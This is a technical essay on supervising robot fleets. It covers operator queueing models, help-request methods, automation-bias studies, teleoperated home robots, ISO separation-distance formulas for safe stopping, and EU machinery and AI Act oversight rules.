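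P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − n)!] × (2/30)ⁿ, summed from n = 0 to N,

and the average wait is W = 2N/(1 − P₀) − 32 minutes.

| Robots | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, fixed number of robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average number of robots working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 min | 1.9 min | 59% | 8.8 |
| 14 | 28 min | 3.9 min | 78% | 11.7 |
| 16 | No finite value | 5.4 min | 86% | 12.8 |

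The system can still handle 16 robots, but on average only 12.8 are working, compared with 15 if they took turns perfectly. A 5.4-minute wait is far too long for an urgent request.

A few long interventions increase the average wait even if the average intervention length stays the same. If nine interventions in ten take 1 minute and the tenth takes 11, the average length is still 2 minutes. But the average wait for 10 robots in the simple queue rises from 4 minutes to 6.5, because other robots wait behind the long interventions.

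Robots wait less when operators share them. In the simple queue, the average wait is 1.6 minutes if two people jointly serve 20 robots, compared with 4 minutes if each serves ten. However, each operator then has to understand 20 robots instead of ten. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) lists uneven workloads and differences in what each operator knows among the problems of working in teams.

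These models also assume that the robots fail independently. If a network fault or a new kind of packaging stops ten robots at the same moment, the last one waits 18 minutes. A staffing plan based on average demand provides too few operators when this happens. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a similar problem with driverless taxis, when a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars standing in busy streets.

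### Deciding which robot gets the operator

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set a budget for help as a target share of time steps. The robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The software sets both thresholds from earlier data so that the help rate should match the budget.

In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game, which stood in for other work. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger raised people's game performance by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. ThriftyDAgger's budget controls how often the robot interrupts, but staying within it doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate.

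If several robots need help at once, the software has to rank them. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque, Chen and colleagues gave each robot a priority score and assigned people to the robots with the highest scores. Their main version ranked robots that had violated a constraint first, then those whose policies were uncertain, then those at high risk of failure. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, it achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the alternatives. The team also tested the method on four real robot arms with two remote operators.

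The simulated supervisors were programs, so they didn't get tired or need time to understand a new scene. A ranking also relies on the robots' own warning signals, so a robot that is confidently packing the wrong item goes to the bottom of the list.

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve real robots running VLAs. Giving them different jobs reduced the overhead of switching between robots. A Teleoperator stayed at one workstation and took over robots that needed help. A Floor Operator watched the fleet, called for takeovers and put objects back in place. One model predicted when a robot needed a takeover, and another predicted when a task was complete.

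After training on data from this arrangement, the robots succeeded in 80–95% of runs on four tasks, with 1.7 to 4.2 times the throughput of the original model. Part of the gain came from software that divided the robots' recordings into progress, idling, recovery and movements that led to failure, and kept the useful parts for training. With the same amount of human recovery data, the success rate improved 1.5 to 3 times as much with the software as without it.

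Six robots per person is a realistic ratio for intensive training. But the Floor Operator was there to see failures that the software missed, so the ratio doesn't show that operators can rely on robots to ask for help. All twelve robots also depended on one Teleoperator, who could drive only one at a time.

Robots can also save human time by learning without corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that share recordings of their runs and the outcomes, which the system uses to improve a π0 policy without new demonstrations or corrections from an expert. The runs must still be labeled as successes or failures, so a fleet of this size needs a reliable way to judge many outcomes.

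### Coming back after passive monitoring

Human-factors research gives little support for the queue models' assumption that the operator performs equally well at all times. People who monitor an automated system often lose track of what it is doing and perform badly when they have to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control* attributes it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust.

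Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control of an automated car when asked to do so without an emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. A system that allowed only the average time would not give the slowest drivers long enough to take over.

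Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed back control. An operator with many robots may need longer, because a driver already knows which car needs attention and has been sitting in it. If the situation allows, moving the arm slowly at the start of a takeover gives the operator time to get oriented.

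Endsley and Kiris (1995) found a similar effect with decisions in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. When an automated system failed, participants who had left navigation decisions entirely to it took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had stayed involved.

Alerts spare fleet operators the constant checking that participants in the Spot study found demanding, but an operator who hasn't been watching knows less about the scene when an alert arrives.

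### Approving whatever the robot suggests

Many help requests include a proposed action, and an operator can get into the habit of accepting it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some of the students had an automated aid that was usually right.

When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments showed it was wrong.

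The first result suggests that an operator who expects the robot to report problems may miss one the robot doesn't report, even when it is visible on the screen. The second gives reason to doubt KnowNo's assumption that the operator always chooses correctly.

Habitual approval is hard to detect because the robot's suggestions are usually right. Suppose an operator gets 50 requests a day and the suggestion is correct in 98% of them. If they approve every request without looking, they will be wrong once a day. Their record will look excellent even though they have corrected none of the robot's mistakes.

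### The problem with rare requests

This problem gets worse as robots need help less often. Suppose a robot works for eight hours between requests and then needs 2 minutes of help. Its fan-out is 480/2 + 1 = 241. An operator with ten such robots gets a call about every 48 minutes and spends most of the shift waiting. With 100 robots, a call comes about every 5 minutes, but each call concerns a robot the operator may not have looked at since the previous day.

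Requests also become harder as the robots learn to handle the easy cases themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work leaves people with the difficult cases and takes away the practice that prepared them. An operator who used to free a stuck carton ten times a day may now get a call only when three jars have jammed together.

People are also worse at finding things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. An operator checking a robot's suggestions is similarly looking for an occasional error among many correct cases, although the task is different and these percentages won't carry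 over exactly.

Airport security deals with this partly by inserting artificial threats into screeners' images. A robot company could similarly insert old requests whose right answers it knows, including some with a wrong suggestion, among the real ones. The operator would get more practice, and the company could measure the operator's error rate, which KnowNo's guarantee leaves out. These tests must never send a command to a real robot, and they take up attention that a waiting robot might need. The interface could also show the camera image but hide the robot's suggestion until the operator has chosen.

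### Remote operators in the home

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, includes human help as part of its home robot product, NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, from October 2026, reports that 1X was accepting pre-orders and planned to begin US deliveries in 2026. Sales in other countries should follow from 2027.

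NEO handles basic chores alone. For unfamiliar ones, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset drives the robot. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the robot was remotely controlled throughout an early press demonstration. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge took more than a minute, folding one piece of clothing took two, and the robot nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

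In this arrangement, the owner decides when the robot needs help, so NEO's remote sessions are weak evidence about whether a robot can recognise its own limits. Appointments keep requests from arriving at random, but they require one employee per robot for the whole session. If every household booked two hours a week, an employee with 40 hours of sessions a week could serve 20 homes.

The employee also sees the inside of the home. SMARTmania describes the main terms:

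- The employee works in the United States and can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled, after the owner lets them in by voice or phone.
- Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control.
- 1X promises to blur people in the video, and the owner can mark rooms that the robot must not enter.
- Sharing data for training is optional, and 1X promises that the robot will work without it.

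These terms give the owner a lot of control, but blurring a face doesn't hide letters left on a table. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can hear as well as see through the robot. Guests and children may also appear in a session that only the owner agreed to. Blocking a room protects it fully, but the robot then can't clean it.

The option to refuse data sharing also conflicts somewhat with 1X's plans. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes so that the company can improve the robot. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X promises not to sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner. TechRadar also quotes a Reddit user who worries that police with a warrant could order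 an operator to search a home through the robot. This is hypothetical, but a promise by 1X about its own employees wouldn't rule it out.

1X appears not to have published how much of NEO's working time is under remote control. Buyers therefore can't tell how often a stranger would need to control the robot in their home, or whether that would happen less as the robot learns.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

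Figure has made a stronger claim about autonomy. On 17 September 2026 it published results from tests of Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, three tasks Figure had trained them on elsewhere.

According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task to succeed. To tidy a room, for example, it had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

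The total was 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version without Figure's pretraining on recordings of human activity succeeded about 9% of the time. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

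The result is impressive for unfamiliar homes, but "without intervention" describes only the successful runs. The total doesn't show in how many of the 183 failures a person had to stop the robot and in how many it only left a toy on the floor. At this rate, a household that gave the robot three such tasks a day would have about 1.3 failures a day.

The test doesn't measure requests for help either, so a robot that reported a toy out of reach would get the same score as one that left it behind without detecting it. An operator with several robots would find the first far easier to supervise.

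### Factories and warehouses

Intervention rates should be easier to measure in factories and warehouses, where robots repeat the same task thousands of times, but companies tend to publish output and reliability figures instead.

InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026) reports Figure's claim that its robots sorted parcels for more than 24 hours in May 2026 without a failure or any remote control. In a separate ten-hour contest, three robots taking turns sorted 12,757 parcels, while a team of interns who took their legal breaks sorted 12,926.

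A day without failures is encouraging, but it is a short test. If failures occur randomly at a steady rate, 24 hours without one is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence limit, with an average of one every eight hours. Figure had also planned an eight-hour run and extended it because it was going well. To compare this claim with others, a buyer would need to know what counted as a failure and whether anyone touched the robots or the parcels.

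BMW's pilot with the earlier Figure 02 lasted longer, at ten months. Market Business News reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions. These figures show that the robot did useful work, but not how often a worker had to restart it or correct a part. Staffing would be very different if a worker had to intervene once an hour rather than once a week.

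AIR, a factory robot from the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026), starts each job under human control and learns from the recordings until it can work alone, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for unfamiliar situations. The company claims 98% reliability for an earlier two-armed system that handled cables. If that means 2% of cables need help, a robot handling 60 an hour would call the operator about once every 50 minutes. But if the company counts cables the operator helped with as successes, the 98% figure isn't enough to work out how often the robot calls.

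The number of humanoid robots doing paid work may also be smaller than announcements suggest. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics had $174,362 in revenue in the first half of 2026 and three robots at its flagship customer. With so few robots, one difficult week could noticeably change an intervention rate, so a company should publish its operating hours alongside the rate.

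### A comparison from driverless taxis

Waymo has a much larger fleet, and its remote workers give more limited help. In February 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that these workers guide the company's cars but don't drive them. Some of them are in the Philippines (SFist, *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). According to a company spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents'* (2026), they mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the car. The car takes the answer into account and keeps driving itself.

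At the hearing, Senator Ed Markey objected that a remote worker's information could be out of date and that the connection could create security weaknesses. Peña could not say how many workers were overseas. That month, Waymo told senators that about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty at any one time.

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026), from four months later, gives a rough idea of the fleet's size. Dividing 4,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 57 cars per agent. The ratio in February was probably lower because the fleet was growing, and some cars would have been parked or charging.

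Even an exact ratio of cars to agents wouldn't show how often the cars ask for help, because it doesn't show how busy the agents are. At 30 seconds per answer, an agent with 57 active cars would be busy all the time if each car asked every 28 minutes, and half the time if each asked about once an hour. If a robot arm needed two minutes of remote control per request, one operator could not handle as many arms at the same help rate.

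The recall also points to a limit of relying on cars to ask for help. Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. If a car's software doesn't recognise a closure as a reason to stop, it may not ask an agent about it, however many agents are on duty.

### Demonstrations need an autonomy label

A video of a robot folding a shirt can look the same whether a policy worked alone, a person controlled the robot, or a person corrected the policy twice. For example, Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks and talking to guests in October 2024. SMARTmania reports that remote operators controlled part of what the robots did, and that Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage.

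Suppose two companies each report that their robot completed 95 of 100 tasks. One robot did all 95 alone, and the other did 60 alone and 35 with an operator's help. One operator could perhaps look after many robots like the first, but would have to step in on more than a third of the second robot's tasks.

A useful label would state who controlled the robot during each part of the film and how many attempts it took. For a longer trial, the company should also publish the operating hours, the number and length of interventions, and whether the robot asked for each one or a person noticed the problem first. Two robots with the same intervention rate can need different amounts of supervision if one asks whenever it needs help and the other has to be watched constantly.

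## Keeping people safe while the robot fails or waits

A help request can prevent a broken jar or a wasted hour, but it is too slow to stop a moving arm from hitting someone. A request takes seconds to reach an operator and get an answer, while a robot close to a person has to start braking within a fraction of a second. Protecting people therefore requires equipment that works independently of the model.

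### How much room a robot needs to stop

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with people. It includes a formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it touches someone who is walking towards it. In the notation of *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the distance is

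S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s are heading towards each other. The robot's safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
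| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for a reaching arm and for errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.30 m |
| S_p | Separation distance | 1.19 m |

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, a study of a robot arm, uses a version of the formula with speeds and times:

S_p = (v_r + v_h) × t_r + (v_r/2 + v_h) × t_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_r and v_h are the speeds of the robot and the person, t_r is the reaction time and t_s is the stopping time. The formula halves v_r during braking because a robot that slows steadily to a stop averages half its starting speed.

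More than half of the 1.19 m comes from the person's own walking. Slowing the robot still helps a great deal, because a slow robot stops sooner and leaves the person less time to walk into it. With the same braking force, the distances are:

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.61 m |

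Safety software normally calculates the distance for each moving part of the robot, including its tool and whatever it is carrying. This is easy for a robot that always handles the same carton. A kitchen robot that picks up a 40 cm ladle may reach 40 cm further, so its installer has to measure the load or allow for the longest object the robot may carry.

### Why an operator can't take the scanner's place

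If the robot sends a help request when someone approaches and an operator presses stop 2 seconds later, the person walks 3.2 m in that time, nearly three times the separation distance. With 2 seconds in place of 0.1, the formula gives 6.13 m for a mobile robot, which is longer than many kitchens. A fixed arm can't travel that far, but the person can still walk into its reach.

Two seconds would also be a very fast response. In the driving-simulator study of takeovers, people took up to 25.7 seconds to resume control. A delay that long would require a distance of about 68 m. An operator busy with another robot might take several minutes to look at the request.

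Average times are not enough for a safety function. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* notes that two general standards for safety-related controls, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, require engineers to use validated worst-case processing times and to consider hardware faults. Engineers can measure the slowest response of a scanner and its controller, but they cannot give a comparable limit for an operator, because the operator may have left the room.

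The larger problem is that the robot may not ask the operator for help at all. ISO 13849-1 grades safety controls by how often they fail dangerously, and performance level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one such failure per million hours. Suppose someone walks into a robot's path once an hour and a runtime monitor misses one in five of these cases. The monitor would fail dangerously once every five hours on average, which is 200,000 times the limit. This comparison is rough because the standard's figure mostly covers equipment faults, not errors by a learned detector. But a faster operator wouldn't reduce these failures, because the operator never hears about the cases the monitor misses.

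Even that miss rate is generous, because most runtime monitors learn from task success, not from danger to people.

### The layers below the model

ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for people and robots to share a space: safety-rated monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting (Association for Advancing Automation, *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*). According to *Cobot Safety*, an online guide, all four are now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. ISO published the second edition of that standard in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). National changeovers take longer. For example, the Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (ÚNMS SR, 2025), replaces that country's 2012 version from 31 March 2027.

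With a monitored stop, the robot stands still while someone is in its area and can resume when they leave. Hand guiding lets a person push the arm where it should go, while a safety-rated limit restricts the arm's speed. Speed and separation monitoring uses the formula above to slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it before contact.

Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard it can be. If the moving parts have an effective mass of 10 kg, their kinetic energy (½mv²) is 5 joules at 1.0 m/s but only 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. The risk of injury also depends on what the gripper is holding. A force of 50 newtons spread over 10 cm² of a padded surface is a firm push, but the same force on the tip of a knife can cause a serious wound, and a hot pan can burn someone even at low force.

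Safety-rated equipment triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone too close. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The table compares both stops with a help request.

| Layer | What triggers it | Works when the model is wrong? | Works when the network is down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help request | The model, or a monitor that scores its work | Only if one of them detects the problem | Only with an operator on site |
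| Speed and separation monitoring | The measured distance to a person | It has to | It has to |
| Protective stop | A scanner, light curtain or gate switch | It has to | It has to |
| Power and force limiting | Built-in limits on force and speed | It has to | It has to |
| Emergency stop | A person at a button | It has to | It has to, so a button in a remote operator's app isn't enough |

These layers work this way only if the policy can't override them. The policy may send target positions for the next half second, but a separate safety controller must be able to slow the motors or cut their power regardless of those targets. After the stop, the robot should discard the remaining actions, as it would before a takeover.

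The EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold there, makes much of this law. An emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The Regulation also requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A help request is even less suitable as a substitute, because it depends on the robot to point out the danger, while an emergency stop lets a person act on a danger they can see.

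Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and its protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop. If the connection fails while a remote operator is driving an arm, the arm must therefore bring itself to a safe state. It also shouldn't carry out a delayed command when the connection returns.

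None of this requires the robot to understand its task. A scanner can stop an arm that is about to hit someone, but it can't detect that the robot is putting a phone on the stove.

### Stopping is not always safe

A fixed arm with an empty gripper can usually stop and wait for hours. For many other robots, freezing creates a new problem.

| Situation | What can go wrong if the robot just stops | A better way to wait |
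|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a glass jar | The gripper opens when it loses power | A gripper that stays closed without power, or the jar on a clear surface |
| Arm holding a hot pan | Someone bumps into it, or the contents spill | The pan on a heatproof surface and the burner off |
| Wheeled robot in a doorway | It blocks the way out | A parking place beside the door |
| Two-legged robot | It falls over if it loses power | A stable crouch or kneel |

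Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine cuts power to its motors after a normal stop, but leaves the power on during an operational stop while the control system monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must not create new risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. An arm holding a hot pan would normally need an operational stop, since it has to keep the pan level.

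Cutting power at the separation distance can be dangerous with a balancing robot, because the robot may fall over. Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 m tall and its scanner cuts the power when someone comes within 1.19 m. The robot is tall enough to fall on that person. If it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the fall releases up to about 620 joules, compared with 5 joules for the moving arm in the earlier example.

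Such a robot has to move into a stable posture before it switches off, which takes time. If a humanoid walking at 1.0 m/s needs one second to halt and kneel, instead of 0.3 seconds to brake, the formula gives 2.66 m. The robot also needs power and balance control until it is stable, so the balance software becomes part of the safety system.

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, has built a posture of this kind into its newest robot, unveiled in September. The robot is designed to work close to people, which the company claims it can do safely (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Kneeling is sensible because it leaves the robot less far to fall. But a demonstration of one encounter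 doesn't show how reliably the robot kneels while carrying a box, on a ramp, or when a person approaches from behind.

### Choosing where to wait

The best place to wait depends partly on how long the wait will be. Let h be the risk per minute of holding an object, m the risk of moving to a safer state, and w the risk per minute once there. Moving is safer if the expected wait T is longer than

m / (h − w).

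Suppose a robot holding a hot pan has a 1% chance per minute of spilling it. Putting the pan down carries a 2% risk, and the risk after that is 0.1% per minute. The two options are equally risky if the wait for help is 0.02/(0.01 − 0.001), or about 2.2 minutes. In the earlier queue model, the average wait was 1.9 minutes when an operator had 10 robots and 5.4 minutes when an operator had 16. With these invented risks, the robot should keep holding the pan if the operator has 10 robots and put it down if the operator has 16.

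The calculation holds only if the robot can still put the pan down. If the robot is asking for help because its policy can't control the pan, the same policy may spill its contents on the way to the counter. The movement to a waiting state should therefore be simple, and the installer should test it separately from the task. The robot can also check for a clear, heatproof surface before it lifts the pan.

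A single fixed movement isn't always enough. RESCUE's recovery script helped in one setting but made recovery less likely with some weakened policies. The experiment measured whether the robot could still finish its task, not whether people nearby were safe, so it is only indirect evidence about waiting.

### When helping means reaching in

A help request can also create danger by bringing a person closer to a robot that isn't working properly. Someone asked to "please free the jar" may put a hand between the gripper and the shelf. A robot waiting for help is often still powered, and its software may be ready to continue as soon as the obstruction is gone.

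Remote operation adds another risk. If two people divide the work as in the HELP experiments, the Teleoperator might start an arm while the Floor Operator is reaching under it.

Under the Machinery Regulation, if a machine has more than one control position, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. The operator at each position must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. A remote operator with one camera on the gripper can't see who is standing behind the arm, so the robot needs its own way of detecting people.

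The Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this isn't hazardous. That may be reasonable when somebody has walked past a robot and a scanner shows the area is clear. After someone has reached in to free a jar, it is safer for the robot to wait until that person deliberately restarts it.

### A standard for robots that have to balance

The standards for ordinary robots don't fully cover balancing robots at industrial sites. According to a proposal to ISO for new work, balancing robots were already in use at such sites, but ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial environments.

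ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots, on legs, wheels or anything else, that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under review, so its requirements could change. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, writes that the work began in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would mean completion around mid-2028.

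Even when finished, ISO's draft standard won't cover many of the robots people plan to use. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, and a pan of boiling oil might count as one. Robots whose speed and direction of travel are *solely* under an operator's control are excluded too, but the standard would presumably cover a robot that walks by itself and only occasionally needs an operator to take over. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on integrating these robots into particular applications.

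### The EU rules and their dates

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Some older documents give 14 January, but a correction moved the date, as IBF Solutions records.

The Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for some machines that use machine learning but, according to the certification company Intertek (2025), doesn't explicitly define it in technical terms. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, Intertek says that even a model whose parameters stay fixed after installation may count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek's interpretation would include most VLAs, but a narrower one might include only robots that keep learning, such as one that adds its operator's corrections to a memory.

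On human oversight, lawyers usually cite Article 14 of another law, the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee how they function and ensure that they are used as intended, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed how this requirement applies to robots.

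The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex of product laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 14 isn't one of them. Instead, the European Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

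| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

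August 2028 is the relevant date for most robots. Between January 2027 and then, a robot maker may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements without a specific rule on overseeing its AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that these requirements still apply in full during that period, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

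The new requirements won't cover every robot with a VLA. In general, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside conformity assessment. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The provider must *intend* a safety function to prevent or reduce such risks. Systems intended only for convenience, automation or user assistance don't perform one.

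If a manufacturer describes help requests as a convenience that keeps work moving, they would therefore probably not be a safety function. They may still meet the definition, however, because it also includes components whose failure causes danger. If the manufacturer relies on the requests to keep the robot from injuring people, it is much harder to deny that they have a safety purpose.

### Does calling an overseer count as oversight?

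A robot that calls its operator when it needs help fits well with one of the Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles, reproduced by Certifico, which is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Answering occasional requests takes less sustained concentration than watching ten video feeds all day. The principles also require the interface to suit its operators, including on machines with self-evolving behaviour.

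Relying on the robot to ask for help fits a duty of effective oversight less well, because the operator can only respond to what the robot reports, and the robot is the system the operator is supposed to oversee. When the robot doesn't detect its own mistake, as in Covariant's banana demonstration, the operator has no reason to step in.

People may also check the robot less as it improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critique of Article 14 as worded at the time, argues that people come to trust an accurate system, and that the more they trust automation, the less likely they are to detect its failures. On this view, requiring a human overseer is least effective where the AI is most capable. The experiments on automation bias described earlier support this concern, though they don't show that oversight is useless.

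So a robot that alone decides when to call its operator probably shouldn't satisfy Article 14 or a similar rule for machinery. The arrangement is much easier to defend if the operator can also look in and stop the robot at any time, and if someone regularly reviews runs in which it didn't ask for help. Those reviews mainly measure how often the robot misses a problem. An operator who watches each of ten robots for one minute in ten will see only about a tenth of the brief failures that the robots don't report. It is unclear how regulators will treat such combinations, because the Commission still has to write the requirements for machinery.

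The Machinery Regulation will also have rules on supervising autonomous mobile machinery. CEN, the European standards committee, lists among the changes new definitions of "supervisor" and "supervisory function" and a new section on that function. These provisions are part of the requirements for mobile machines, so they may affect a warehouse robot or a humanoid but not an arm bolted to a bench.

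In the United States, workplace safety law has traditionally covered robots through general rules instead of a standard written for them. Employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Other rules require guards on dangerous machines and require workers to cut off and lock the power before many kinds of servicing. These duties apply even if the robot usually asks for help. The rule on locking the power may matter most in practice, because it may cover clearing a jam after a help request. These rules protect workers, so they do little for people with robots at home.

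### Injuries so far

No published report appears to describe an injury caused by a language-conditioned robot that asks its operator for help. Near misses have been reported, such as when 1X's NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher under remote control during a press demonstration.

The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety because few of these robots work near people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoids quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms. Some of the robots that do work, such as those in BMW's pilot, are kept behind barriers, so a lack of injuries there is better evidence that the barriers work than that the robots behave safely around people.

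Showing that a robot rarely injures people takes many hours of operation. If a robot works for H hours without injuring anyone, and injuries occur randomly at a steady rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/H. Even if BMW's robot injured nobody in its roughly 1,250 operating hours, that record would be compatible with one injury every 420 hours. To show that the rate is below one in 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, a company would need 600,000 hours without an injury, equivalent to 300 robots working full-time for a year with people around them.
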